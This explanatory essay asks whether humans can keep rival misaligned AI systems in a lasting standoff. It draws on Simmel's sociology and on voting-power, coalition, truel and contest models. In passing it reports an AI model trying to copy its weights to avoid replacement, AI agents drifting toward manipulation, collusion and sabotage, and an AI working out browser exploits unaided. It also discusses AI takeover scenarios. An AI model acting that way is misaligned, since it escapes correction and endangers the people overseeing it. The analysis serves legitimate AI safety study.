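# Keeping contests among AI systems undecided so that humans hold the deciding role

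## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An undecided contest, or standoff, is a rivalry in which no party has defeated or absorbed the others and none is about to. Some people who worry about powerful AI systems hope that a standoff among those systems could keep humans safe, even if humans could trust none of them, because each system would need human help against the rest. The opposite is an outright winner, a party that no remaining party or coalition can resist. People who write about states call that position hegemony, and people who write about AI call the party that holds it a singleton. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe a future with one dominant AI as unipolar and a future shaped by several AIs as multipolar.

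Suppose humans can no longer control two AI systems. Each system wants most of the world's energy and computing hardware, and there isn't enough for both. Both are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what humans want, and either would probably push humans aside if it had no rival. Humans still run many of the power stations, chip factories and ports. Neither system can overpower the other without human help, but either would win with it. Both therefore make offers to humans, who can set terms even though they are weaker than either system. Humans are pivotal, meaning that they can change which side wins by joining or leaving it.

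If A wins anyway, the offers stop, probably for good. One party holding everything looks very much like what mathematicians call an absorbing state, a condition that a process cannot leave once it has entered it. The approach also works only within a certain range of AI strength. Humans would not need it against weaker systems, and if the systems were much stronger, human help might be worth nothing to anyone.

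The proposal concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein restrict their argument to such systems, which they describe as strategic and power-seeking. Today's rivalry in AI is between companies and between states, which use AI systems as products and tools. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, describes the apparent plan of the leading Western laboratories as a race to build the first self-improving AI while giving up only as much safety as the race requires. People decide on that race and expect to collect its gains. A customer who drops one company's model for another's puts pressure on a company, but this is little evidence of whether the two models, if they ever had ambitions, would compete for the customer's support.

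### Simmel's third party

The underlying idea appears in the German sociologist Georg Simmel's *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, published in English in 1902, which examines what changes when a third member joins a pair. The newcomer may serve the group by mediating or arbitrating, or may use the position for its own benefit. Simmel called a third party who gains from a conflict between two others the *tertius gaudens*.

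Sometimes the third party gains without doing anything. Two rivals hold each other in check, so it gets something that one of them would otherwise have contested. Or one rival does it a favour to annoy the other. Simmel traced the early English laws protecting labour partly to Tory spite against Liberal manufacturers. Humans might benefit from A and B in this way for a time, but they would have no say over how long it lasted.

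Simmel wrote more about the third party whom both rivals court. He distinguished two cases that bear directly on AI. In the first, two parties are already enemies and look for help, and the third party's choice of a side sets off the real fight. In the second, they become enemies because both want the third party's favour, and its choice ends the quarrel. In both cases the third party can set conditions because it has not yet decided. Humans who committed themselves firmly to A would therefore give up most of what led A to accommodate them.

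In Simmel's account, the third party does not have to be very strong. The strength it needs depends only on how the rivals' strengths compare with each other, and when these are nearly equal, a tiny addition decides the outcome. This is why small parties in a parliament can extract large concessions. A weak humanity would have no hope if this claim were false, so Simmel's two qualifications matter just as much. He noted that England gave up seeking possessions on the continent and became the "holder of the balance" between France and Spain, but that a power that stays at a distance and acts only as a threat loses much of its force, so it needs to be considerable to begin with. In an earlier essay, *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* (1896), he wrote that a wholly dependent subordinate will often be crushed between quarrelling superiors, but that the position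 reverses when the subordinate has some power of its own and some freedom in using it. Humans who relied on A and B for their food, electricity and news would be close to Simmel's crushed subordinate, however evenly matched A and B were.

Simmel's broadest example of a courted third party is the buying public in a competitive market. Buyers depend completely on sellers as a group but hardly at all on any one seller, and sellers even try to guess wishes that buyers haven't expressed. Simmel added that a coalition among the sellers would reverse the relationship. Any third party who gains from a rivalry loses the advantage when the two rivals unite. William the Conqueror and his successors, for example, could override both Anglo-Saxon and Norman law because the two peoples could not agree on a common law, and royal power shrank as the peoples merged.

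Rivals don't have to unite to reach a settlement, which is an agreement that ends or limits a conflict, possibly at a third party's expense. In English industry, trades fought over which of them had the right to a given job, and employers exploited the quarrel to hold wages down. The remedy under discussion in Simmel's day was a fixed wage for each kind of work, whoever did it. The trades would have stayed as separate as before, and employers could still have chosen between carpenters and shipbuilders, but they could no longer have used one to lower the other's wages.

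Finally, a third party can cause the conflict from which it profits, which Simmel discussed as *divide et impera*, or divide and rule. Mild versions only keep others from combining, as when a government bans associations. Stronger ones rely on jealousy or suspicion. Venice, for example, rewarded informers so generously that nobody could trust a neighbour enough to plan a revolt. In the most extreme version, the third party starts an open fight and keeps its own role hidden.

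### Three strategies and what they share

These ideas lead to three strategies for AI. One is to have many rivals, so that humans, like Simmel's buyers, can always turn to another system. Beren distinguishes two versions of such a world. In an "AI-oligopoly", a handful of systems face each other, and game theory can describe their moves directly. In a "fully diluted" world, there are so many AIs that the population models of economics and evolution fit better.

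In another strategy, humans act as a balancer, a third party that supports whichever side is losing. England played roughly this role. It is the reverse of the simplest method of divide and rule in Simmel's essay, which is to back the stronger rival until the weaker one is defeated and then turn on the survivor. That method suits a third party that can beat the survivor, but humans who used it on A and B would create an outright winner.

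The remaining strategy is staggered capability, in which AI systems differ in strength by planned steps instead of being equal or widely separated. Simmel described a precedent for this too. He reported that the Incas split a newly conquered people into two roughly equal halves and gave each a chief, with one chief ranked slightly above the other. Equal chiefs might have led a revolt together, and a clearly inferior chief would have accepted second place. With a slight difference, the higher chief claimed full authority and the lower one saw no reason to give in. For AI systems the steps would partly be in time, so humans would have to manage the leading system's head start, or lag time, over the next. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a model of how head starts affect the chance of a single winner. The Incas assigned ranks as conquerors, but humans would not be in that position with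 A and B. They could plan the steps only early on, while they still controlled the training.

All of this works only under the same conditions:

- The rivals stay rivals. They don't merge, and they don't reach a settlement that leaves humans out.
- Humans can tip the outcome. They hold something that both sides want and are free to give it to either.
- Nobody wins. This depends a good deal on decisiveness, which is how strongly an advantage in resources turns into a higher chance of winning. Where decisiveness is low, a system with 60 percent of the resources wins only a little more often than it loses. Where it is high, that system wins almost every time.

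The last two conditions are in some tension. If humans can contribute enough to decide the contest, they can also end it, so keeping it undecided would require them to be able to pick the winner but never do so.

### Brin and rivals that report on each other

David Brin, a science-fiction writer, is the best-known advocate of keeping AIs in competition. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes him on what would reassure him: ordinary humans looking up at "a great diversity of mega minds" that compete vigorously but politely, under civil rules.

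Unlike Simmel, whose argument was about power, Brin (2025) starts from error in *AI and consciousness*. He argues that everybody is deluded to some degree, AIs included, but people seldom share exactly the same delusions, so they notice each other's mistakes more readily than their own. For most of history, rulers silenced the critics who could have corrected them, and they governed badly as a result. Free speech and less hierarchical societies broke this pattern. Brin argues that AIs already show the rulers' tendency to evade correction. He cites a safety evaluation in which OpenAI's model o1 tried to copy its weights elsewhere when it was apparently about to be replaced. Humans will not be able to follow the reasoning of advanced AIs quickly enough to catch their errors, but other AIs will. Humans should therefore reward AIs for tracking one another, denouncing likely malice or mistakes,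 and explaining the moral choices that humans must still make. People already set lawyers against each other in this way. In a short January essay, Brin (2026) calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators.

Brin (2023) sets out the practical requirements in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*. The most capable AIs need incentives to become separate individuals, because systems controlled by one corporation or politburo cannot be rivals. They also need rewards for exposing a rival's faults, perhaps memory, processing power or access to physical resources. And an AI that grows large while behaving well should earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, sized to keep the competition fair. Brin concedes that this last requirement could be tricky. It is also the one most directly tied to the condition that nobody wins, and an AI close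 to outright victory would have an obvious reason to refuse the reward.

Someone has to keep the AIs divided, and Brin agrees that competition needs rules and referees. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he also admits that open competitive systems are inherently unstable, that cheaters constantly threaten them, and that AIs may find it hard to keep their separate units sincerely competing. He imagines an "overmind" that regulates with a very light hand. But a regulator strong enough to discipline every AI would be close to an outright winner itself, and Brin relies mostly on it choosing restraint. He hopes AIs will see how much more creative open competition has been than hierarchy, and he addresses part of the post to the AIs that will one day read it. The arrangement's survival then depends on whether the AIs like it, and hardly at all on human bargaining power.

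*Mind Children* records an early reply to Brin from Michael Anissimov, who pointed out that many possible minds would have no motive to care about an invitation to join a society. The Foresight Institute answered that the AIs don't need to be grateful, because the advantages of belonging to civilization are so great that joining is the only rational choice. That may be right about civilization, but an AI could still want law and trade with other AIs and see no use for the human members. Brin takes up a related worry in *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re* (2026), the post that announced his book on AI. He cites the study *Agents of Chaos* as showing that AI agents in competition drift toward manipulation, collusion and sabotage. He maintains that rules can tame this, as they have tamed competition among people.

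### Humanity as a coalition member

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar preference by a different argument. If each new AI has a ten percent chance of having goals aligned with humanity's, then a single winner has only a ten percent chance of being aligned. With a large population of AIs, the law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that about a tenth of them will be humanity's advocates. They think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case.

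If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned rises quickly, from 19 percent with two systems to 65 percent with ten and 88 percent with twenty. But this independence is questionable because developers use similar methods and overlapping data, so a flaw that misaligns one system may misalign the others. In the extreme case, twenty systems are no more likely to include an aligned one than a single system is. Even if a tenth of the systems are aligned, they protect people only if they hold a fair share of the power and the other nine tenths don't combine against them.

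This argument doesn't help in the case of A and B, where neither system is aligned. For such cases, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw an analogy to international relations, where smaller states often exert influence through multilateral coalitions. They suggest humanity might do the same even when most AIs are misaligned. The analogy is fairly weak, because a small state brings votes, bases or soldiers to its coalition, and they would still need to show what humans would bring to a coalition of superintelligences.

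They acknowledge that several AIs could fall into long, fruitless warfare, with humanity as a "civilian casualty". They accept that if this risk were large enough, the one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer. Their preference for several AIs is tentative, and it grows stronger as lasting conflict becomes less likely.

### Several AIs, or a contest without end

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want several AIs but would prefer that they not fight. Brin largely agrees. He considers corporate or national titans "forever at war" to be one of three clichés about AI, a replay of six thousand years of feudalism.

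Beren's reasons for seeing advantages in several AIs don't depend on a contest either. If the first advanced AI turns out badly, developers can learn from it and do better with the next. Aligned systems can contain a rogue one if there are enough of them and attack is not much easier than defence. Finishing second in the race means losing market share rather than everything. All of this could hold even if the AIs got along well and human support decided nothing.

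Unlike mere plurality, a contest could gradually erode alignment. Beren also describes how this could happen: an AI that spends part of its effort on helping humans expands more slowly than one that spends everything on expansion, so over time the single-minded systems hold most of the resources. This selection grows stronger the harder and longer the contest is. Keeping AIs at odds so that they go on needing humans might therefore produce AIs that care less and less about them.

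The hope for a permanent standoff thus goes further than anything these writers defend, and it owes more to Simmel. He softens it by saying that the third party does not need the other two to be at war, because tension, or even a certain distance or difference between them, is enough. A and B could trade and never fight, as long as each still had reason to want humans on its side. Buyers have long held that position among competing shops, but a state can stop the shops from attacking each other, and A and B would have no state above them.

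## When the weakest of three parties decides the outcome

Simmel claimed that when two rivals are nearly equal, even a very weak third party can decide the outcome. Voting theory makes this claim precise and shows how quickly the third party can lose that advantage.

A power index measures how much influence a voting rule gives each member, which can differ a lot from the number of votes the member holds. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced one of the two best-known indices in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The index is calculated from every possible order in which the members can join a coalition one at a time. In each order, exactly one member is pivotal, meaning that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal.

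### Strengths of 49, 49 and 2

Suppose AI systems A and B have 49 units of strength each, humans have 2, and any side with 51 wins. No party can win alone, but any two can win together, so the second party to join a coalition is always pivotal, meaning that it turns a losing side into a winning one. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders, so all three have a power index of 1/3, although A is more than twenty times as strong as humans. *Voting Power*, a survey by Napel (2017), gives the example of a council divided 48, 37 and 15 percent. Each member needs just one ally to win, so the member with 15 percent of the votes has as much power as the member with 48 percent.

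If one unit moves from B to A, the strengths become 50, 48 and 2. B and humans together have only 50, so they can no longer win. A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and humans in one each, so the human index halves to 1/6. If one more unit moves from B to A, A has 51 and wins alone, and the human index falls to 0 even though humans still have their original 2 units.

If a side needs more than half of the total strength to win, humans have an index of 1/3 as long as their strength exceeds the gap between A and B, and 0 once the gap is larger. This supports Simmel, but humans would get almost no warning before losing the deciding role. If strength shifted gradually from B to A, the human index would stay at 1/3 until the gap reached 2 units, then drop to 0. A would only have to take slightly more than 1 percent of the total from B to cause this drop, and leads in real contests often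 grow on their own.

The 1/3 is calculated by counting all six orders as equally likely, including the two in which A and B come first and win without humans. It is not the probability that humans will be safe. If A and B never join forces, every winning pair includes humans, who then decide everything, but if A and B always join forces, humans decide nothing. Napel describes such indices as a way to compare the roles that a rule assigns before anyone knows the members' interests, and warns that they may help little in predicting a particular vote.

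### More rivals

Adding more AIs, so that no single one gets near a majority, would mostly lower the humans' score on the index, even though it seems a natural way to protect their role.

With *n* equally strong AIs, humans who are much weaker than any of them, and a simple majority of strength needed to win, the human index depends on whether *n* is even or odd. If *n* is even, humans are pivotal only when exactly half of the AIs have joined before them, because only then can their small strength complete a majority. This puts humans in the middle of the order, and since all *n* + 1 positions are equally likely, the human index is 1/(*n* + 1). If *n* is odd, one side always has at least one more AI than the other, so humans are never pivotal and the index is 0. The index is therefore 1/3 with two AIs, 0 with three, 1/5 with four, 1/11 with ten and 0 with eleven.

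Something similar to this alternation happened in the early Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Luxembourg had one vote, every other member had an even number, and a proposal needed 12. The online introduction *Voting power* explains that Luxembourg could therefore never change a result, and that it would have gained some influence if another state with a single vote had joined. Theorists call a member in Luxembourg's position a null player. Luxembourg's representatives attended and voted like everyone else's, so their lack of power may not have been obvious from the meetings.

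Real AIs would not be exactly equal, so the difference between odd and even numbers would blur, but the dilution would remain. A power index differs from a member's share of the votes because votes come in blocks, and Napel notes that, intuitively, this should matter less as the number of voters grows. Among hundreds of AIs of assorted sizes, humans with 2 percent of the strength would probably have about 2 percent of the power, compared with 33 percent when they faced two near-equal rivals.

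The other well-known measure, the Penrose-Banzhaf index, assigns humans more power. It assumes that every other member picks a side by an independent coin toss, and measures how often the result is close enough for one member to decide it. For very weak humans this is 50 percent with two AIs, about 25 percent with ten and about 8 percent with a hundred, where the Shapley-Shubik index gives less than 1 percent. Napel attributes the difference to what each index assumes. Coin tosses suit votes on a fixed proposal from outside, while the orders used in the Shapley-Shubik index suit coalitions that build up gradually, where the last member needed is the least enthusiastic and can extract concessions. Humans bargaining for their safety would be in a gradual process of this kind. The coin-toss assumption is also doubtful for AIs, because systems with similar training may lean the same way, which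 would make close splits rarer.

Humans could still hope to be like Simmel's buyers, who can always turn to another seller and don't need to decide which one wins. But adding rivals gives humans more choice of suppliers while taking away much of their power to decide the winner.

### Which ally each party wants

Power indices count coalitions but don't account for which ones the parties would prefer. In papers from 1956 and 1959, the sociologist Theodore Caplow tried to work out those preferences for groups of three. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates his theory mathematically. Caplow assumed that the strengths of coalition members add up, that a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to, and that everyone would rather control two others than one. He distinguished eight types of triad, and the table gives example strengths for each.

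| Type | Strengths | Coalitions that Caplow expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Any pair |
| 2 | 3, 2, 2 | The two weaker members |
| 3 | 2, 2, 1 | The weakest with either of the others |
| 4 | 3, 1, 1 | None |
| 5 | 4, 3, 2 | The weakest with either of the others |
| 6 | 4, 2, 1 | None |
| 7 | 3, 2, 1 | The strongest with either of the others |
| 8 | 2, 1, 1 | The strongest with either of the others |

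Types 3 and 5 favour the weakest member most, because it belongs to every coalition that Caplow expected and has two possible partners. If A and B each have a strength of 49 and humans have 2, the triad is type 3. If A leads slightly, at 49.5 to 48.5, the triad is type 5, and humans can still choose their partner. At 50, 48 and 2, it becomes type 7, where A chooses and B and humans compete to be its partner. At 51, 47 and 2, it is type 6, where A has no reason to ally with anyone.

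Caplow's reasoning about type 3 is less comforting than the table. The two strong members don't want to ally with each other because neither could control the other. Each prefers the weak member because it expects to be in charge. By Shenoy's count, humans allied with A would control only the defeated B, while A would control both B and the humans. Humans can therefore infer very little from A's eagerness for their support about how A would treat them after winning.

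In Type 7, an alliance between the two weaker members can block the strongest but never take control. Caplow dismissed the alliance for that reason, but blocking is enough for humans who want the contest to stay undecided. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) built a model in which a balance of power preserves every state without outside enforcement. According to *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025), stability in that model requires one party to control exactly half of the resources. Strengths of 50, 48 and 2 meet this condition, but it fails if the strongest party gains or loses a single unit, so it would be very hard to maintain in practice.

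People behave to some extent as Caplow expected. *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition* (Vinacke, 1963) reports that in earlier laboratory games with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players regularly allied against the strongest, even though any pair would have won. With strengths of 3, 1 and 1, where the strongest player could win alone, players still formed alliances in one sixth to three fifths of games. Some of this probably reflects a human sense of fairness that AIs might not have.

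In Vinacke's own experiment, forty triads of students competed against other triads for money. Members voted on joint decisions, with votes in proportion to their assigned strengths. Most triads formed an alliance of all three members in more than half of their games. In the earlier board game, where the only opponents were inside the group, just two of thirty male triads ever formed such an alliance. A weak member's bargaining position thus depends on the stronger two having no more important opponent outside the group. If A and B came to regard humans as that opponent, humans would lose that bargaining position.

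### The three-way duel

In the voting examples, parties can combine their strengths, so the weak party matters as an ally. In a truel, a duel among three, each player acts alone and tries to eliminate one of the others. The weakest player benefits because the other two aim at each other.

Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, analyze an ordinary truel (a three-person duel) before turning to quantum versions. The weakest player hits its target with probability 1/3, the middle player with probability 2/3, and the strongest player never misses. They take turns firing in that order until one is left, and anyone may fire into the air instead of at an opponent. The middle and strongest players aim at each other because each would rather face the weakest in the final duel.

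Suppose the weakest player passes by firing into the air. Two things can follow:

- With probability 2/3, the middle player hits the strongest. The weakest now shoots first in a duel with the middle player. It wins that duel with probability (1/3) / (1 − 2/3 × 1/3) = 3/7, where the product is the chance that both miss and the duel starts again.
- With probability 1/3, the middle player misses, and the strongest kills it. The weakest has a single shot at the strongest, hits with probability 1/3, and otherwise dies.

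The weakest player's total chance of survival is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40 percent. The middle player survives with probability 24/63, and the strongest, who never misses, with probability 14/63. If the weakest player fired at the strongest instead, its chance would fall to 59/189, about 31 percent, because a hit would give the middle player the first shot in the duel that follows. Firing at the middle player would lower its chance further, to 50/189, about 26 percent, because after a hit the strongest player would be certain to kill it.

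The weakest player's advantage doesn't depend on shooting first. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral choose the next shooter at random and give the players hit chances of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Their survival chances are 29, 35 and 36 percent respectively, so the less accurate players are more likely to survive. If everyone picked targets at random, survival would be proportional to skill, and the weakest player would have about a 22 percent chance. The whole 14-point difference comes from the other two players aiming at each other.

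Weakness does not protect the weakest player. If the middle and strongest players stay as they were and the weakest hits with probability *p*, its chance of surviving by passing is *p* × (2/(2 + *p*) + 1/3). For small *p* this is roughly 4*p*/3, so its chance of survival falls almost in proportion to its ability to do harm.

| Weakest player's hit chance | Weakest survives | Middle survives | Strongest survives |
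|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| 1/10 | 12.9% | 57.1% | 30.0% |
| 1/100 | 1.3% | 65.7% | 33.0% |

If the weakest player's chance of hitting is only 1/100, the other two still ignore it and passing is still its best move, but it has almost no chance of winning the duel that follows. Similarly, if humans could seriously damage an AI only one time in a hundred, they would be ignored while two AIs fought each other, then almost certainly lose to the winner.

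Staying out can also be a mistake. *Distribution of winners in truel games* (Toral and Amengual) gives the general condition for when the weakest player should pass and when it should fire at the strongest. Passing relies on the middle player to eliminate the strongest, so it fails if the middle player is too weak. With hit chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, for example, the weakest player has a 15.1 percent chance of surviving if it passes and a 16.5 percent chance if it fires at the strongest. Humans facing a dominant A and a feeble B would have to join in against A.

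*Truels, or the survival of the weakest* covers how additional players make things harder for the best shot, since everyone aims at it. But additional players also create a new danger for the weakest. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) gives an example with two perfect shots, a middling player and a weaker fourth. If the middling player kills a perfect shot, the other perfect shot kills it next. If it kills the weakest player instead, it becomes the weakest of the remaining three, nobody aims at it, and it wins with probability 0.66. Its best move is therefore to kill the weakest player. A middling AI might likewise want the position that humans hold.

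The larger problem for a permanent standoff is that a truel normally ends with one survivor. Even in the most favourable row of the table, the weakest player dies 60 percent of the time, and it survives only by winning outright. Humans who hope to live among several surviving AIs therefore need the fighting not to start.

In some versions of the three-way duel, nobody shoots. Flitney and Abbott point out that if all three players are perfect shots with unlimited rounds, nobody wants to fire, because whoever eliminates one opponent immediately becomes the other's target, so all three survive. A known last round would undo this, since nobody can retaliate against a player who fires last. The outcome also depends on what players value. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023) studies two players who gain from each turn they stay alive and get no separate reward for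 a kill. Neither has a reason to start shooting if both always hold fire, or to stop if both always shoot, so a peaceful outcome depends on what each expects of the other.

The three-way stalemate also depends on the third player being dangerous. If a harmless bystander replaced one of the perfect marksmen, either of the others could fire first, and nobody would be left to punish it. Humans would help keep the peace between A and B only if they could still hurt the winner.

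### Votes and shots as models of AI power

The voting model assumes that 51 units always beat 49. Some contests among AIs might work that way, for example where a vote or a legal threshold decides who controls a resource. In most conflicts, the stronger side is more likely to win but not certain to. Polborn and Polborn use a standard formula in which a side of strength *a* beats a side of strength *d* with probability *a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α). The exponent α measures decisiveness. With α = 2, the 2 human units raise A's chance against B from 50 percent to only 52 percent. With α = 20 they raise it to 69 percent, and with α = 100 they raise it to 98 percent. A majority vote is the case in which α is infinite. Very weak humans can therefore be kingmakers only where contests are extraordinarily decisive, and in such contests a small error in their support would produce an outright winner.

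Humans also fare badly when contests are less decisive. In Polborn and Polborn's model, the last two parties fight each other unless α is exactly 1. A sufficiently weak party therefore stays out of the first fight and then faces the winner alone. With α = 2, humans with 2 units would have about a one in 600 chance of beating an AI with 49. The model leaves out losses from war, which could deter well-matched parties from the final fight but would do little to protect humans so much weaker than their opponent.

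Even a party strong enough to affect the outcome may have no free choice. When α is large and no party has more than half of the strength, the middle party can attack the strongest and count on the weakest to help. Suppose the strengths are 45, 35 and 20 and α = 8. If peace held, each party would keep its share, so the weakest would have 20 percent. Once the middle party attacks, the weakest has a 0.3 percent chance of being the final winner if it stays out and a 0.9 percent chance if it joins the attacker. It therefore joins, and the attacker wins everything about 82 percent of the time. The weakest party's help is sought after, as in Simmel's account, but it will almost certainly lose the share it would have kept in peace.

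Humans would be in a better position if they controlled something that no side could replace, which in voting terms is a veto. Napel notes that one can represent the United Nations Security Council, ignoring abstentions, by giving each permanent member 7 votes and each other member 1, with 39 needed to pass. The permanent members' weight comes from being necessary, not from their size. Suppose that winning takes human cooperation plus at least one AI, perhaps because humans alone can keep the chip factories running. Humans are then pivotal in every order except those in which they come first. With two AIs their index is 2/3, twice what it was before, and with *n* AIs it is *n*/(*n* + 1), which grows with the number of AIs. If winning takes humans plus a majority of the AIs, the index still stays near 1/2 for large *n*. The dilution that made extra rivals unattractive applies when humans merely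 add a little strength to one side, but not while every side needs them.

Shots are a reasonable model where one party can badly damage another without help, for example by cutting its power supply or sabotaging its hardware. But the truel removes a defeated player and gives the shooter nothing, whereas an AI that defeated a rival could presumably run more copies of itself on the rival's machines. Amengual and Toral study a version closer to this, in which a player who is hit joins the shooter's side. They describe it as three people trying to convert each other to their opinions. With the same abilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the strongest player's opinion wins most often, at 38.6 percent, and the weakest player's chance of winning falls from 36 percent to about 23 percent.

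## Why a contest between rivals tends toward one winner

Even if A and B are equal and neither makes mistakes, chance alone will eventually give one of them everything. Suppose each starts with five units of some resource. In each exchange, a fair coin flip determines which one takes a unit from the other, and the contest ends when one side has nothing left. When one side has *k* units and the other has 10 − *k*, the contest lasts another *k* × (10 − *k*) exchanges on average, or 25 from the 5-5 start. About half of such contests end within 19 exchanges, one in ten lasts beyond 50, and fewer than one in a hundred lasts beyond 100.

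The coin gives both sides an equal chance in each exchange, so a lead doesn't tend to grow or shrink. From 6-4, the next exchange is as likely to produce 7-3 as 5-5. The process stops only at 10-0 or 0-10, its two absorbing states. A side that is ahead 6-4 has a 60 percent chance of ending up with everything, equal to its current share.

Chance alone takes much longer to produce a winner when each exchange involves a smaller part of the total. With 100 units, 50 on each side, the average rises to 2,500 exchanges, though AI systems might get through that many quickly.

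### The advantage of size

In most real contests, holding more makes it easier to take more. A simple model sets each side's chance of winning an exchange equal to its share, so the leader at 6-4 has a 60 percent chance of winning the next exchange instead of 50 percent. A contest that starts at 5-5 then lasts about 9 exchanges on average, and a side ahead by 6-4 ends up with everything 75 percent of the time.

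Levine and Modica (2017), in *Intervention and Peace*, built a more general model to explain why wars without outside help usually end in victory for one side. It has five parts:

1. Two societies divide a region into units of land, which include the people and factories on them. At most one unit changes hands in each period.
2. Each society has a "unit power", which measures how well it turns a unit of land into strength. Its total strength rises with both its unit power and its land. In the simplest case, total strength is one multiplied by the other.
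3. A society's chance of taking a unit rises with its own strength and falls with its opponent's. In some periods nothing changes hands.
4. The chance that a society loses a unit is proportional to ε^*r*, where ε is a small number and *r* is the society's resistance to loss. With zero resistance, a loss is an ordinary event. With a resistance of 2 and ε = 0.01, its chance is of the order of one in ten thousand.
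5. The weaker society has no resistance, and a society that holds all the land has some.

From any divided position, the weaker society can lose a unit through ordinary bad luck. Each loss weakens it further, so a series of ordinary events can lead to its total defeat. Recovery from total defeat has to start with a very unlikely event. Levine and Modica prove that as ε shrinks toward zero, the system spends nearly all its time with one society holding everything. If one society has more unit power, it is nearly always the dominant one, regardless of which society led at the start. If their unit power is equal, either may dominate.

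Dominance in this model lasts a very long time but is not permanent. To reverse it, the loser has to win a run of unlikely exchanges. The expected wait is on the order of ε^−*R*, where *R* is the sum of the resistances along the way, or about a million periods with ε = 0.01 and *R* = 3. Levine and Modica allow for revolts even against a society that holds all the land. An AI that had deleted every copy of its rival would face less risk of reversal, so its victory might be closer to a true absorbing state.

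Levine and Modica compare their third assumption with Lanchester's Law, an older rule from military theory that leaves out luck. In its best-known form, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the other's size, and the difference between the squares of the two sizes stays constant. If a force of 55 units fights a force of 45 until the smaller one is destroyed, the larger one has √(55² − 45²), or about 32, units left.

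The theorem depends heavily on the weaker side having no resistance. Levine and Modica restrict it to regions without strong natural barriers, since mountains can keep even a weak state safe. They find few historical cases where military technology protected both sides without such barriers, and suggest Rome and Persia as a possible example. If A and B each had some resistance when they were nearly equal, their standoff could last as long as dominance does in the model. Outside help can also prevent one side from becoming dominant, and Levine and Modica treat it separately.

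Hardware that a rival could neither seize nor corrupt would protect an AI system as a mountain range protects a country. Current software offers little protection of this kind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The model used published security fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each and without human input. The researchers ran the test offline and couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. Better AI may also help defenders close such holes, so the balance between attack and defence among much stronger systems remains very uncertain.

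### How much a lead is worth

The size of a leader's advantage depends on decisiveness, the exponent *m* in Polborn and Polborn's contest formula. If the two sides have resources *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first side's chance of winning is *R*₁^*m* / (*R*₁^*m* + *R*₂^*m*). A side with 55 percent of the resources wins 55 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 3 and 88 percent at *m* = 10. The results below apply this formula to every exchange in the ten-unit contest.

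| Decisiveness | Average number of exchanges from 5-5 | Chance that a side ahead by 6-4 wins everything |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0 (a fair coin) | 25 | 60% |
| *m* = 1 | 8.9 | 75% |
| *m* = 3 | 5.8 | 88% |
| *m* = 10 | 5.0 | 99% |

A contest that starts at 5-5 takes at least five exchanges, so at *m* = 10 the winner of the first exchange almost always wins the rest.

In some contests, each side wins part of the prize. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied contestants who can seize and defend resources with no authority above them, and who divide their effort between production and fighting. He concluded that such anarchy can be orderly and lasting, but only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy or to a complete lack of structure.

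A calculation shows why *m* = 1 is the critical value. Suppose that in each round A and B fight over everything, use the same fraction of their resources for fighting, and receive shares equal to their chances in the formula. Each round then raises the ratio between their shares to the power *m*. If they start at 60-40 and *m* = 0.5, the split becomes 55-45 and then about 53-47, so they converge. At *m* = 1 they stay at 60-40. At *m* = 2 the leader's share rises from 60 percent to 69, 84 and then 96 percent in three rounds.

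Small differences in effort also matter much more as *m* approaches 1. If A puts 10 percent more of its resources into fighting than B does, the ratio of A's share to B's settles at 1.1^(*m*/(1 − *m*)). This gives A 52 percent at *m* = 0.5, 70 percent at *m* = 0.9 and 99.99 percent at *m* = 0.99. B can fail Hirshleifer's income condition well before its share falls that low. If B needs 35 percent of the resources to keep its data centres running, it would not survive a stable 70-30 division.

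*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) also places Hirshleifer's breakdown at a decisiveness of 1, but finds that when each side is a group, the mixture of fighting and production survives above that value, although it becomes easier to upset. It survives because members of a group would rather leave the fighting to one another. This would help if A and B were loose populations of agents with their own interests. If each were thousands of copies with a single goal, the copies would have less reason to shirk, and Hirshleifer's version would probably fit better.

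*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models players who inherit power that gradually wears away, invest to add to it, and then compete for a prize. The winner consumes the prize, so winning doesn't make anyone stronger. Extra power is worth most to players who are closely matched, so near-equals have a strong reason to keep up with each other. A player who falls far behind has less and less reason to invest, which economists call the discouragement effect. Papazyan finds that competition can keep power evenly shared in a small group, but in a sufficiently large group, power always ends up with one or a few players.

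This result is fairly good news for a standoff between two AIs, since each would work hardest when the other was close. But it comes from a contest over something that winners use up. A and B would compete for energy and computing hardware, which would make the winner stronger in the next round.

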